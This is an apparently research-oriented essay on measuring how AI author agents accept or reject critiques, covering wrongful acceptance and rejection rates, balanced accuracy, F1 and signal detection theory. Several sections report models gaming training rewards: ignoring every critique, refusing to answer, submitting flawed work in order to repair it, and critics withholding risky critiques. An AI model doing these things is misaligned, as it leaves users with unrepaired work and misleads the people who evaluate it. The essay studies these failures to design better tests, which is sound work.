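A reasonable compromise is to run the author many times on each task, save both correct and flawed outputs, and replay them in new conversations with critiques chosen to fill the cells of the design. The style and mistakes are then the author's own, and every protocol starts from the same work. If the author never fails a task, flawed work has to come from planted defects, and the experimenter should report those results separately.

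### Feedback Indices: planted answers with planted rebuttals

*Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (Dunlap, Parent and Widenhorn, 2026) used planting to test 17 combinations of OpenAI model and reasoning setting on two introductory physics problems. One asked for the speed of a basketball at the bottom of a ramp and gave three options. The other showed a picture of a ball swinging on a string and asked which of five paths it would take when the string broke.

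The researchers wrote a short explanation for every option. They planted one explanation as the model's earlier answer, then had the user call it incorrect and offer another as the right one. Each ordered pair of different options appeared ten times per model, with six pairs for the ramp and 20 for the ball. In some pairs the planted answer and the rebuttal are both wrong, so the design includes invalid critiques of wrong answers, which bare challenges leave out.

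The paper defines 14 indices. Three of them bear directly on contest protocols:

- Accepts Wrong Rebuttal is the share of wrong rebuttals whose answer the model adopts, which corresponds to WA.
- Defer-to-Truth is the share of right rebuttals whose answer the model adopts, which corresponds to 1 − WR.
- Selective Deference is (Defer-to-Truth − Accepts Wrong Rebuttal + 1)/2. It is 1 for a model that always chooses correctly and 0.5 for one that treats right and wrong rebuttals alike.

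The table gives the three indices, abbreviated AWR, DTT and SD, for five of the 17 combinations.

| Model | Ramp: AWR | DTT | SD | Ball: AWR | DTT | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| o3 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
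| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

On the ramp problem, all 17 combinations accepted every right rebuttal and differed only in how many wrong ones they accepted. On the harder ball problem, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning had the lowest AWR, but it also refused 85% of the right rebuttals because it kept the planted answer almost regardless of what either party said. Its Selective Deference score was barely above chance. In general, models that answered a problem well on their own were less likely to follow wrong rebuttals to it.

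AWR still pools two cells, wrong rebuttals of right answers and wrong rebuttals of wrong answers. The split was even for the ramp, but for the ball, three quarters of the wrong rebuttals attacked a wrong answer. GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning had an AWR of 0.25 on the ramp, yet it never gave up a right answer. All of its errors came from switching from one wrong answer, a ball that slides without friction, to another, a solid ball that rolls. The best answer treats the basketball as a hollow ball that rolls, so the rebuttal was partly right and the switch was an improvement. A single figure for all wrong rebuttals doesn't show this difference, so a contest test should report WA separately for flawed and correct work.

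Dunlap and colleagues used only two problems, both from physics, so their study demonstrates a method but cannot support a general ranking of models. They did not calculate statistical significance, used only one wording for the rebuttal, and acknowledge that some planted answers were unlikely. GPT-5 with high reasoning solved the ramp problem in all 40 unaided attempts, yet two thirds of its planted answers were wrong. Planting wrong answers lets an experimenter study rare mistakes, but the resulting averages do not describe ordinary use.

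### Cues that give validity away

Even with every cell filled, an author can unintentionally game the test if valid and invalid critiques look different. The most common flaw is probably that mistaken critiques are vague ("this seems fragile") while valid ones cite a failing case. An author that accepts every specific critique will then score well without checking whether any of them are correct.

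The way a critique is written affects whether models accept it. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) reports that models accept a challenge more often if it includes reasoning, even when the reasoning is wrong. Casually phrased feedback also swayed them more than feedback phrased as an evaluation, even when it had little or no justification. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), models received wrong suggestions along with the problem. Some of the models that did best without suggestions, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, became highly vulnerable when the suggestion came with a misleading justification written by a model. If only the invalid critiques in a test had such justifications, the test would overstate WA, and if only the valid ones had them, it would understate both error rates.

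Natural critiques may contain cues too. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* describes small models trained to predict which of CodeRabbit's comments developers would reject. The best reached an F1 score of 76%, which combines the share of predicted rejections that are real with the share of real rejections that the model finds. The signal may be weak, though, because developers rejected more than half of the comments. If the F1 score refers to rejections, always predicting "rejected" would score about 72%.

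| Cue | How it gives validity away | How to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Only valid critiques name an input or a line | Name an input, the alleged result and the expected result in every critique |
| Length | Real defects get longer explanations | Set the same word limits for both classes and compare the averages |
| Tone | The writer sounds unsure of invented defects | Have one writer or model phrase all critiques from the same template |
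| Difficulty | The author can refute invalid critiques at a glance | Match the amount of code the author must read or run to decide |
| Subject | Invalid critiques are mostly about style, valid ones about crashes | Use each type of complaint in both classes |

The difficulty of checking a critique is the hardest of these to match. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* describes an agent that complained about the grammar of an already correct message, which anyone could check by reading one line. An invalid critique of this kind is a poor match for a valid one about how two files interact. One way to measure difficulty is to give independent checkers the work and the critique, and record how long they take and how often they are right.

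*Don't Blame The Preferences* closely matches its correct and incorrect rebuttals. The researchers had a model invent convincing support for a wrong answer when the initial answer was right, and equally convincing support for the right answer when the initial answer was wrong. Both kinds of rebuttal used the same templates and cited made-up papers. These rebuttals would be unfair in a contest protocol that lets the author check evidence, because the author would find that the cited paper does not exist and might reject a correct claim for a good reason.

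The experimenter should match valid and invalid critiques in how they open, but should not remove real evidence. The reviewer can produce a failing case at the author's request only if the critique is valid, and a good protocol should use that difference. For Patch A, the reviewer could open by claiming that the function returns 2,050 for an ordinary reading of 100 milliseconds and a timeout of 4,000, or that it returns 51 for readings of 100 milliseconds and 2 seconds. Both claims are specific, and only running the function shows that the second is true.

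A simple check for leftover cues is to show a separate model the critiques without the work and ask which are valid. If it does clearly better than chance, the critiques themselves contain cues to their validity. The three patches above pass this check by construction once each critique appears equally often as valid and invalid.

### Who decides which critiques are valid

Hidden tests are the most convenient source of truth for code. The *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) turns the issue in each human reviewer's comment into an executable test and hides the tests from the agent that revises the code. It keeps only cases that a coding agent can reliably resolve when given the human comment. In a test of contest protocols, this filter would help separate an agent's unwillingness from its lack of skill, but would also remove some of the hardest valid critiques.

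A critique may be valid even when the work passes a test suite, since the suite may not try the input the critique concerns. *Autonomous Code Review* (2026) therefore treats passing hidden tests as an operational outcome, not a complete measure of whether an issue has been resolved. Tests can also be too strict. *TestJack* (2026) instructs auditing models to accept an added test only if the task requires the behaviour it checks, and to refer doubtful tests to a human. The experimenter should write a test for every critique, including the invalid ones, and check each test against the specification.

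An experimenter who seeds a defect in otherwise sound work knows what is wrong with it, provided the change really breaks something. Tsui had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into solutions to school mathematics problems, then used a second model to confirm that each mistake led to a wrong final answer. Seeded defects are easy to make and identify, but they may be simpler or stranger than natural ones.

Work such as research papers often has no test to run, so experts have to judge whether a critique is valid. *ReviewCritique*, a dataset that *DIAGPaper* uses, contains reviews of 100 papers. Area chairs, the senior academics who oversee reviewing at a conference, marked 1,374 segments of these reviews as valid and 364 as invalid. Experts can label critiques that no test can check, but their labels are expensive and experts disagree.

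It takes less work to draw labels from disputes that have already happened. For *CoCoReviewBench*, Deng, Ke and colleagues (2026) collected reviews of 3,900 machine-learning papers and used language models to split them into single opinions. Where an author explicitly rejected an opinion, a model decided who was right using the meta-review, the area chair's summary of the case. Doctoral students checked a sample of 50 papers and judged 66.8% of the labels from these disputes correct, with 79.8% for accepted papers and 50.0% for rejected ones. Deng and colleagues explain that the students tended to side with the reviewer when a negative meta-review did not discuss the disputed point, so the students may have marked some correct labels as wrong.

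A more serious problem for contest tests is that the method can find a mistaken critique only if somebody objected to it. If the human author conceded the point or let it pass, the critique stays in the data labeled as correct. Those cases probably include the most persuasive mistakes, which matter most for testing wrongful acceptance. Developers' replies to review agents have the same weakness. Discussions like these are a good source of realistic critiques, but someone should relabel them without seeing how the author responded.

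### How wrong labels distort the scores

Even a few wrong labels can make a good author look much worse. Suppose an author with a true WA and WR of 0.10 receives 1,000 valid and 1,000 invalid critiques, and 10% of each class is mislabelled. Of the 1,000 critiques labelled invalid, 900 really are, and the author accepts 90 of them. The other 100 are valid, and the author accepts 90 of those too. The measured WA is 180 out of 1,000, or 0.18, and half of the apparent errors are correct decisions. The measured WR rises to 0.18 in the same way.

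If e is the share of critiques labelled invalid that are really valid, and the labelling errors are unrelated to the author's decisions, then

measured WA = (1 − e) × WA + e × (1 − WR).

If a third of the labels were wrong, roughly the rate in Deng and colleagues' disputes, the same author's measured wrongful acceptance rate would be about 0.37. If half were wrong, it would be 0.50. Wrong labels also make protocols harder to tell apart. With equal-sized classes and 10% of labels wrong, the measured gap between two protocols' average error rates shrinks by a fifth.

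When the classes differ in size, wrong labels distort one error rate more than the other. With 1,600 valid and 400 invalid critiques and the same 10% of wrong labels, 160 valid critiques are labeled invalid, alongside only 360 truly invalid ones. The measured WA rises to 0.35, while the measured WR rises only to 0.12. An experimenter might conclude from these figures that the author accepts critiques too readily, although its two true error rates are equal.

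Labelling errors can also inflate an author's score. If a mistaken critique persuades both the labeller and the author, the labeller marks it valid and the author's acceptance counts as correct. This is most likely if the labeller is a language model similar to the author. At least two people should therefore check a sample from each cell against the specification, without seeing the author's decision. The experimenter should publish how often they overturned the original label. Dropping every case on which the checkers disagree would make the labels cleaner but would also remove many of the hard cases, so the results should include scores with and without the disputed cases.

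## Scores that an author cannot win by ignoring every critique

Once the test cases have labels, an experimenter can measure each protocol's rates of wrongful acceptance (WA) and wrongful rejection (WR). Often one protocol has the lower WA and another has the lower WR, so which one scores best can depend on how the experimenter combines the two rates. Four invented protocols illustrate this. Under Comply, the author makes the requested change unless it immediately sees that the critique is wrong. Under Contest, the author may dispute a critique, and both agents must bring evidence. Under Stand firm, the author keeps its work unless the reviewer proves a defect. Under Ignore, the author rejects every critique without reading it.

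| Protocol | WA | WR | Accuracy, half of critiques valid | Accuracy, a tenth valid | F1, half valid | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.675 | 0.455 | 0.745 | 0.675 |
| Contest | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.825 | 0.845 | 0.821 | 0.825 |
| Stand firm | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.675 | 0.895 | 0.552 | 0.675 |
| Ignore | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |

By wrongful acceptance alone, Ignore is perfect, Stand firm comes second and Contest only third.

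Current models can mislead in the same way. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions along with a suggestion that contradicted the model's own answer. When the suggestion came from the user, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%, so Opus 5 looks far less sycophantic. When it came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook, the figures were 27% and 98%. Half of the suggestions were right, so Opus 5 must have rejected at least 46% of the right ones from trustworthy sources, and Sonnet 5 must have adopted at least 96% of the wrong ones. Shapira and colleagues would not count every wrong suggestion Sonnet 5 adopted from these sources as a mistake, because a model often cannot know that a reliable source is wrong this time.

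Plain accuracy, the share of all critiques that the author handles correctly, takes both errors into account:

accuracy = π × (1 − WR) + (1 − π) × (1 − WA),

where π is the share of critiques that are valid. For Ignore, WA is 0 and WR is 1, which leaves 1 − π. If only a tenth of the critiques are valid, Ignore scores 0.90 and beats Contest, although it repairs nothing. An experimenter who takes critiques straight from a careless reviewer could therefore pick Ignore as the best protocol. With a very good reviewer the opposite happens, because an author that accepts everything has an accuracy of π.

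### Balanced accuracy and Youden's index

Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the share of invalid critiques that the author refuses and the share of valid critiques that it accepts, which gives (2 − WA − WR)/2. The formula does not include the proportion of critiques that are valid.

An author that ignores whether critiques are valid has a balanced accuracy of 0.5, however often it accepts them. Suppose it accepts every critique with the same probability q. It then accepts a share q of the invalid critiques, so WA = q, and refuses a share 1 − q of the valid ones, so WR = 1 − q. Balanced accuracy is therefore (2 − WA − WR)/2 = 0.5. This holds for always refusing (q = 0), always accepting (q = 1) and tossing a coin (q = 0.5). Plain accuracy is qπ + (1 − q)(1 − π), where π is the share of critiques that are valid. When π is below one half, plain accuracy is highest if the author refuses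 every critique.

Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1)/2, where J = 1 − WA − WR is Youden's index, a measure from medical testing. J is also the share of valid critiques that the author accepts minus the share of invalid ones that it accepts. J is 0.65 for Contest, 0.35 for both Comply and Stand firm, and 0 for Ignore. A negative J means that the author accepts a larger share of invalid critiques than of valid ones.

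*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to use the index. It studies language models that judge how often other models misbehave, and shows that J is the fraction of a true difference in misbehaviour rates that appears in the judge's measurements. The same algebra applies to authors, who accept a share WA + J × π of all critiques, where π is the share that are valid. If a better reviewer raises π from 20% to 70%, the share accepted rises by 32.5 percentage points under Contest, by 17.5 under Comply or Stand firm, and not at all under Ignore. J therefore measures how much the author's behaviour depends on the quality of the criticism.

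Balanced accuracy can greatly change how robust a model looks on real results. Qu and colleagues tested four small models against unanimous peers, and Gemma-2-9B seemed by far the most robust. If wrong peers count as invalid critiques and right peers as valid ones, Gemma's balanced accuracy is 0.43, compared with 0.39 for Mistral-7B, 0.40 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.51 for Qwen2.5-7B. None did meaningfully better than the 0.5 expected by chance, though the questions the models first got wrong were probably harder, which lowers these scores.

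*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) reports an apparent improvement that disappears when both kinds of error are counted. Lee asked small open models multiple-choice questions, challenged their answers without giving a reason, and altered the internal activations of one model, Qwen3-4B, to make it keep its answers. The share of right answers it abandoned fell from 6.1% to zero, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, so balanced accuracy slipped from 0.54 to 0.51.

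Dunlap and colleagues also use balanced accuracy, which they call the Selective Deference index, and Bui reports it too.

Balanced accuracy gives both classes equal weight, so if a tenth of the critiques are valid, one wrongful rejection lowers the score as much as nine wrongful acceptances. Collot and colleagues describe two judges that looked for rule violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which contained one. Judge A found 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while Judge B found 47 and raised 69. B scores higher on plain accuracy and F1, but A scores higher on balanced accuracy, 0.81 to 0.75. Collot and colleagues call A the right choice, and it is for their purpose of comparing models. Someone who had to investigate every alarm by hand might reasonably prefer B.

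### What F1 leaves out

Machine-learning papers often report F1, which for an author agent is

F1 = 2 × valid accepted / (2 × valid accepted + invalid accepted + valid refused).

An author that ignores every critique gets an F1 of zero because it accepts no valid ones. However, F1 does not count the invalid critiques that an author correctly rejects, so an author that wrongly accepts 15 of 100 invalid critiques gets the same score as one that wrongly accepts 15 of 10,000, provided they make the same decisions on the valid critiques.

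F1 also depends on the share of critiques that are valid. Contest scores 0.82 when half of the critiques are valid and 0.51 when a tenth are, even though the author behaves the same way in both cases. When 80% are valid, an author that accepts every critique scores 0.89, higher than Contest's 0.87. F1 therefore prevents an author from winning by rejecting every critique, but not by accepting every one.

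The result changes again if the experimenter treats refusal as the positive class, a natural choice in a study of sycophancy. F1 then counts the invalid critiques that the author refuses and omits the valid ones that the author accepts. When half the critiques are valid, Comply and Stand firm swap scores, and Ignore rises from zero to 0.67. When a tenth are valid, Ignore scores 0.95 and Contest 0.91. If a paper reports F1 without naming the positive class, readers cannot tell which kind of bad author gets the higher score.

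In 100,000 simulated comparisons, Collot and colleagues used different scores to choose among three judges. They picked the best judge 75.2% of the time with balanced accuracy, 67.5% with plain accuracy and 61.7% with F1. The best judge was the one that most accurately ranked models by how often they broke a rule. That criterion is closely tied to Youden's index, so the simulation does not show that balanced accuracy is best for every purpose.

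### When to set a limit on each error

Balanced accuracy gives Comply and Stand firm the same score, 0.675, although Comply accepts 60% of mistaken critiques and Stand firm leaves 60% of the reported defects in place. Few people choosing between them would be indifferent. Averaging also lets a very low rate of one error offset a high rate of the other. For example, a protocol with a WA of zero and a WR of 0.35 would tie with Contest at 0.825.

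Separate limits on WA and WR are better when a high rate of either would make the protocol unusable. Suppose the function that averages response times feeds an alarm system. A crash would silence the alarm, and so might a careless edit to working code. The team could require both WA and WR to be at most 0.25, a standard that only Contest meets. Ignore fails any limit on WR below 1, no matter what share of critiques is valid. If several protocols pass, the team can rank them by balanced accuracy.

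The drawback is that a small difference near the limit decides whether a protocol passes. A protocol with a WR of 0.24 passes and one with 0.26 fails, even if the gap is due to chance. The experimenter should therefore set the limits before seeing the results and justify them by how the errors would affect the work. An average is more useful in early research, when nobody knows yet which errors will matter.

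Researchers disagree about whether to combine the two rates. Collot and colleagues argue for a single number because a pair may leave no clear winner. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist and Update*, propose using both rates as the measure. Publishing both rates beside the balanced accuracy takes almost no extra work and lets readers apply their own weights.

The separate rates matter even when overall scores are similar. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) reports that programs that grade agents' work can have similar F1 scores but err in opposite directions. Using GPT-5.4 in a grader called Gandalf removed about 78 undeserved passes per run and added about 44 undeserved failures.

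A protocol may also fail to produce a decision, for instance when the exchange runs out of time. The work then stays unchanged, which looks like a correct refusal if the critique was invalid. *AgentProofBench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that check the work of web agents, reports balanced accuracy, gives no credit for "unknown" verdicts or errors, and counts them separately. A contest test should do the same, or a protocol that often crashes will have an undeservedly low WA.

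### Persuasion-Balanced Training

The clearest demonstration of what one-sided scores miss dates from 2024, and developers have since replaced the models it used. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues train models on a balanced mix of resistance and acceptance, a method they call Persuasion-Balanced Training.

To build the training data, they had Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B discuss trivia questions for up to four turns. At each turn the speaker wrote several replies, each from a different prompt, and these formed a tree of possible conversations. Some prompts asked for persuasion by logic, emotion or credibility, while others told the agent to agree whenever possible or never to change its answer. Each reply earned a point if its own answer was right, plus the points of all the replies that followed from it, so a reply that prevented later mistakes scored well.

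When two replies to the same message gave different answers, the higher-scoring reply became the preferred example and the other became the rejected example. Examples that called for resistance were more common, so the researchers discarded some to balance the set. They also trained versions on only resistance examples or only acceptance examples, keeping the number of examples the same. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-70B, averaged over three training runs.

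| Training | False claims adopted | Right answers kept under bad arguments | Wrong answers corrected after good arguments | Average of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accept only | 85.8% | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resist only | 15.1% | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Balanced | 22.7% | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

The false claims come from a separate test in which an opponent argues for a wrong answer over several rounds. Like WA, this test measures only resistance, and resist-only training scores best on it. The two-way test gives the opposite result. Resist-only training scored below the 50% that Ignore, a model that never changes its answer, would have scored.

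Surprisingly, resist-only training did not help even with the cases that called for resistance, where the model scored 50.7%, compared with 54.5% without training. The model had to state the right answer to get credit, and some training runs produced a model that refused to answer questions. Such a model never gives in to the other agent, but it still gets both halves of the test wrong. In other replies, the model simply disagreed with whatever the other agent said. The data may have encouraged this, since the prompt for resistant agents told them always to disagree, even if that meant introducing a wrong answer. Resist-only training also contained no cases in which accepting the other agent's answer was better.

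The results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 16.5 points on the resistance cases. The collapse also did not occur in the two smaller models, where resist-only training raised the score on those cases from 25.3% to 64.7% and from 27.1% to 54.7%. But in all three models, it reduced the share of wrong answers corrected from about 60% or more to between 14% and 22%.

The researchers also examined how a balanced version of Llama-3.1-8B decided whether to switch answers. The probabilities that the model assigned to its own answer and to the proposed one predicted its choice about 96% of the time, and how confident the other agent sounded made no significant difference. Comparing the plausibility of two answers is sensible for trivia, but a model that does this may not examine the evidence in a critique, which could be decisive in a contest over code.

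Balanced training carried over to teamwork. When the 70B model debated with an untrained 8B model, balanced training raised the team's average accuracy from 71.7% to 74.2% and made the result depend much less on who spoke first. Resist-only training left the 70B model weaker than its 8B partner, and debating with the 70B model consistently made that partner perform worse.

### Using the score as a training reward

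If developers train an author on a score, the author may learn to exploit weaknesses that a comparison of a few protocols would never reveal. Yang and Yeung fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with a reward that counted only resistance to pressure. Before training, the model resisted 28% of the pressure and updated on 88% of the genuine evidence. Afterwards it resisted all of the pressure, including wording it had not seen, but updated on only 1% of the evidence. The average of the two rates fell from 0.58 to about 0.5, and the trained model was very close to Ignore.

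Rewarding correct final answers does not reliably teach models to accept valid corrections. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained three models of about seven billion parameters and tested them on 1,000 questions that the models had first got wrong. A simulated user tentatively offered the right answer. Models fine-tuned to disagree with mistaken users accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections, and models rewarded for the final answer alone accepted 35.9% to 50.2%. Models also rewarded for each reasoning step that reduced uncertainty about the right answer accepted 64.8% to 79.6%. Models that were only prompted to reason step by step accepted 60.9% to 75.2%, but they were very prone to adopting users' errors.

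A model can also learn to give its best answer at the first attempt and never revise it. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counters this with a bonus for the second attempt, equal to a constant α times the change in correctness. The bonus is α if the second attempt corrects a wrong answer, −α if it makes a correct answer wrong, and zero if correctness doesn't change.

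In a contest, if accepting a valid critique always repaired the work and accepting an invalid one always damaged it, the average bonus would be

α × [π × (1 − WR) − (1 − π) × WA].

If half of the critiques are valid, this equals α × J/2. Contest would earn 0.325α, Comply and Stand firm 0.175α each, and Ignore nothing. If only a tenth were valid, the other three protocols would earn less than zero, so Ignore would score best. Depending on the mix of critiques, the same bonus can train an author to tell valid critiques from invalid ones or to ignore them all, so the training set should contain equal numbers of valid and invalid critiques.

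The bonus also gives the author an incentive to submit flawed work and repair it after the critique, if the author produces the original work during training and receives credit for the whole exchange. Training on saved work that the author cannot alter removes this incentive.

Basing the reward on the text of a reply opens other loopholes. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) reward a model for staying close to the answer it would give to the same evidence without pressure. This reference answer changes with the evidence, so the model is not rewarded for refusing to change its position. However, a vague reply that neither supports nor contradicts the reference could still score fairly well, so they added a reward for adopting the position that the evidence supports and a penalty for hedging. An author agent could be similarly vague by promising to "consider"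 every critique, which is another reason to base the reward on changes to the work.

Even a well-designed reward may not correct an author that already refuses every critique. Mohsin and colleagues use a common training method that samples several replies to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every sampled reply refuses the critique, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Developers should therefore check WR during training, before the author starts refusing every critique.

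Training a model both to withstand unsupported pressure and to update on evidence helps, but not always. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on one or both of these goals. On a fact-checking dataset, training Llama-3.1-8B only to withstand pressure cut unjustified retreats by 32.9 points, but it also cut justified updates by 48.9 to 53.7 points. Training it on both goals cut unjustified retreats by 26.4 points and slightly increased justified updates. However, joint training failed to improve both in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

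In that study, every justified challenge came with a reference note and no unjustified one did, so a model could do well by checking for a note without judging its content. Yang and Yeung avoided this cue by using the same disagreement in both classes and varying only the user's stated reliability.

The reward also depends on accurate labels. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* points out that a grader that passes bad work may reinforce it, while one that fails good work mainly slows learning, though the study measured neither effect. In contest training, labelling a mistaken critique as valid would reward the author for damaging its own work.

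Reviewers can also learn to withhold critiques. *Critique-RL* (2025) describes critics that were rewarded based on how the author's answer turned out. They became overly conservative and encouraged the author to leave its answers unchanged. If author and reviewer train together, low wrongful acceptance (WA) may then mean only that the reviewer has stopped raising risky critiques.

### When ignoring critiques is right

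One objection to balanced accuracy is that it always gives Ignore a score of 0.5, so it can't show when the reviewer should be switched off. If nearly every critique is mistaken, ignoring them all may be the best policy, because even a careful author will accept a few and damage good work, and reading them takes time.

Lee's experiment shows when challenging a model's answers improves its accuracy. If a model starts with accuracy a, corrects a share c of its wrong answers when challenged and abandons a share k of its right ones, its accuracy changes by (1 − a)c − ak. The challenge therefore helps only if a is below c/(c + k). When Lee challenged OLMo-2 7B on a set of science questions, the threshold was 74.2%. The model started at 76.6% and lost 1.2 points, though a loss that small could be due to chance. Qwen3-4B started higher, at 85.9%, but it rarely abandoned a right answer, so its threshold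 was 93.2% and it gained 3.9 points.

Ignoring every critique can also look like the best policy when the test limits the author's replies too tightly. On general-knowledge questions, Qwen3-4B lost 1.3 points when Lee limited its replies to 96 tokens (word fragments) and gained 5.7 when the limit was 1,024, though the loss could be chance. The longer limit raised the share of wrong answers it corrected from 12.3% to 43.2%. Lee tested small models with challenges that had no content, so the thresholds do not carry over to agents that receive specific critiques.

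Balanced accuracy is the right measure of how well an author distinguishes good critiques from bad ones under a protocol. Deciding whether to use the reviewer at all requires a score that also depends on the share of critiques that are valid. Ignore should get the best score only when the reviewer is nearly worthless. Plain accuracy meets this requirement for the four invented protocols, since Ignore comes first only if fewer than about one critique in nine is valid. If no critiques are valid, no protocol can beat Ignore, so a test made up entirely of invalid critiques cannot show that a right of reply is worth having.

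## Telling better judgement from greater stubbornness

Suppose a new contest protocol halves the rate of wrongful acceptance (WA) but doubles the rate of wrongful rejection (WR). The author may have become better at spotting mistaken critiques, or merely harder to persuade. Balanced accuracy can't show which, since it gives Comply and Stand firm the same score. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception and memory, measures an observer's ability to distinguish two kinds of case separately from their general readiness to say yes.

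### Sensitivity and criterion

In this theory, each critique gives the author some evidence that it is right, and the author accepts it if the evidence exceeds a threshold. Valid critiques give more evidence on average, but some give less than some invalid ones. A report of a real crash may be poorly argued, and a mistaken report may point to a suspicious line of code. The author will therefore make some errors wherever it sets the threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces wrongful rejection and increases wrongful acceptance, and raising it does the opposite.

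Two numbers describe such an author. Its sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the average evidence for valid critiques and the average for invalid ones, in standard deviations. Its criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A positive c means that the author demands a lot of evidence, and a negative c means that it accepts critiques readily. If the evidence in each group follows a normal distribution with the same spread, then

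d′ = z(1 − WR) − z(WA)

c = −[z(1 − WR) + z(WA)]/2,

where z(p) is the point on a standard normal distribution with a share p of the distribution below it. Comply accepts 95% of valid critiques and 60% of invalid ones. Since z(0.95) is 1.645 and z(0.60) is 0.253, its d′ is 1.39 and its criterion is −0.95.

| Protocol | Valid critiques accepted | Invalid critiques accepted | d′ | c | Balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy if c were 0 |
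|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 95% | 60% | 1.39 | −0.95 | 0.675 | 0.757 |
| Contest | 80% | 15% | 1.88 | +0.10 | 0.825 | 0.826 |
| Stand firm | 40% | 5% | 1.39 | +0.95 | 0.675 | 0.757 |

Comply and Stand firm distinguish valid from invalid critiques equally well and differ only in their thresholds, while Contest distinguishes them better. Ignore has no d′, because z(0) is infinite. When a rate is exactly 0 or 1, experimenters commonly add half a case to each count before calculating d′.

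The difference is easier to see on a graph with the share of invalid critiques accepted on the horizontal axis and the share of valid critiques accepted on the vertical axis. An author that rejects everything is at the bottom left, one that accepts everything is at the top right, and authors that ignore validity lie on the diagonal between them. An author with a fixed d′ above zero lies on a curve that bows above the diagonal, and its threshold determines where. Psychologists call this curve the receiver operating characteristic (ROC).

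Stand firm is near the left end of the curve for a d′ of 1.39, and Comply is towards the right end. At the curve's midpoint, the author accepts 24% of invalid critiques and 76% of valid ones. Where the author accepts 15% of invalid critiques, the same rate as under Contest, it accepts only 64% of valid ones, compared with 80% under Contest. Contest is therefore on a higher curve, which Comply and Stand firm cannot reach by changing their thresholds.

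Balanced accuracy can rise without any improvement in judgement. If a prompt moved Comply's threshold to the midpoint, its balanced accuracy would rise from 0.675 to 0.757 while its d′ stayed at 1.39. This would be a gain for the team, but adding a sentence to the prompt might achieve it without running a contest.

Real models can also differ mainly in their thresholds. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe two models with balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64 on When2Call, a test of whether a model knows when to use a tool. Gemma-2-9b rarely used the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini used it on most examples, including many where it should not have. The researchers also trained four models to imitate versions of themselves with altered internal activations. This moved the threshold without a significant change in sensitivity. Training on correct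 answers raised sensitivity and also moved the threshold.

Two findings give reason to suspect a threshold shift whenever a remedy for sycophancy lowers WA. Shapira and colleagues instructed models not to defer to the user. The models deferred less to the user, but they also adopted fewer suggestions from sources described as trustworthy, which the instructions hadn't mentioned. The two drops were closely correlated (0.87 for frontier models). Ma and colleagues found that the internal components behind unjustified retreats overlapped substantially with those behind justified updates. Both results suggest that it is hard to increase resistance to bad critiques without also increasing resistance to good ones, though neither proves that sensitivity stayed the same.

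Research on eyewitnesses shows that caution can be confused with accuracy for a long time. Police may show a witness all the faces in a line-up together or one at a time. For many years the evidence seemed to favour showing them one at a time. *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* (Wixted and Mickes, 2025) reports that the first comparison of ROC curves unexpectedly favoured showing them together, as has every significant difference since. In a laboratory study with 6,230 participants, d′ was 1.96 for faces shown together and 1.69 for faces shown one at a time.

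The earlier studies relied on a ratio of correct to false identifications, which mixes accuracy with caution. The same ratio would mislead in a contest test. Stand firm's acceptance rate is eight times as high for valid critiques as for invalid ones, while Contest's is only 5.3 times as high, so the ratio would rank Stand firm first.

### What the theory assumes

The formula for d′ assumes that the evidence is equally spread out for valid and invalid critiques. *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning*, which applies the formula to people judging whether arguments are valid, warns that such data often violate this assumption. *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da* (Levi, Danino and colleagues, 2026) reports that in memory experiments the evidence is typically about 25% more spread out for items people have seen before than for new items.

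A related measure, d_a, allows for unequal spread. If valid critiques were 25% more variable than invalid ones, d_a would be 1.59 for Comply, 1.17 for Stand firm and 1.84 for Contest. If invalid critiques were more variable instead, Comply and Stand firm would swap scores and Contest would score 1.89. Contest scores highest either way, but the tie between the other two depends on assuming equal spread.

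Levi and colleagues simulated experiments in which two conditions had the same true sensitivity but different thresholds. The usual measures often showed a significant difference in sensitivity that did not exist. In earlier simulations that they cite, this error became more common as samples grew, until every experiment produced it. One of the faulty measures is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, which in a contest test is Youden's index, so the same problem applies to balanced accuracy.

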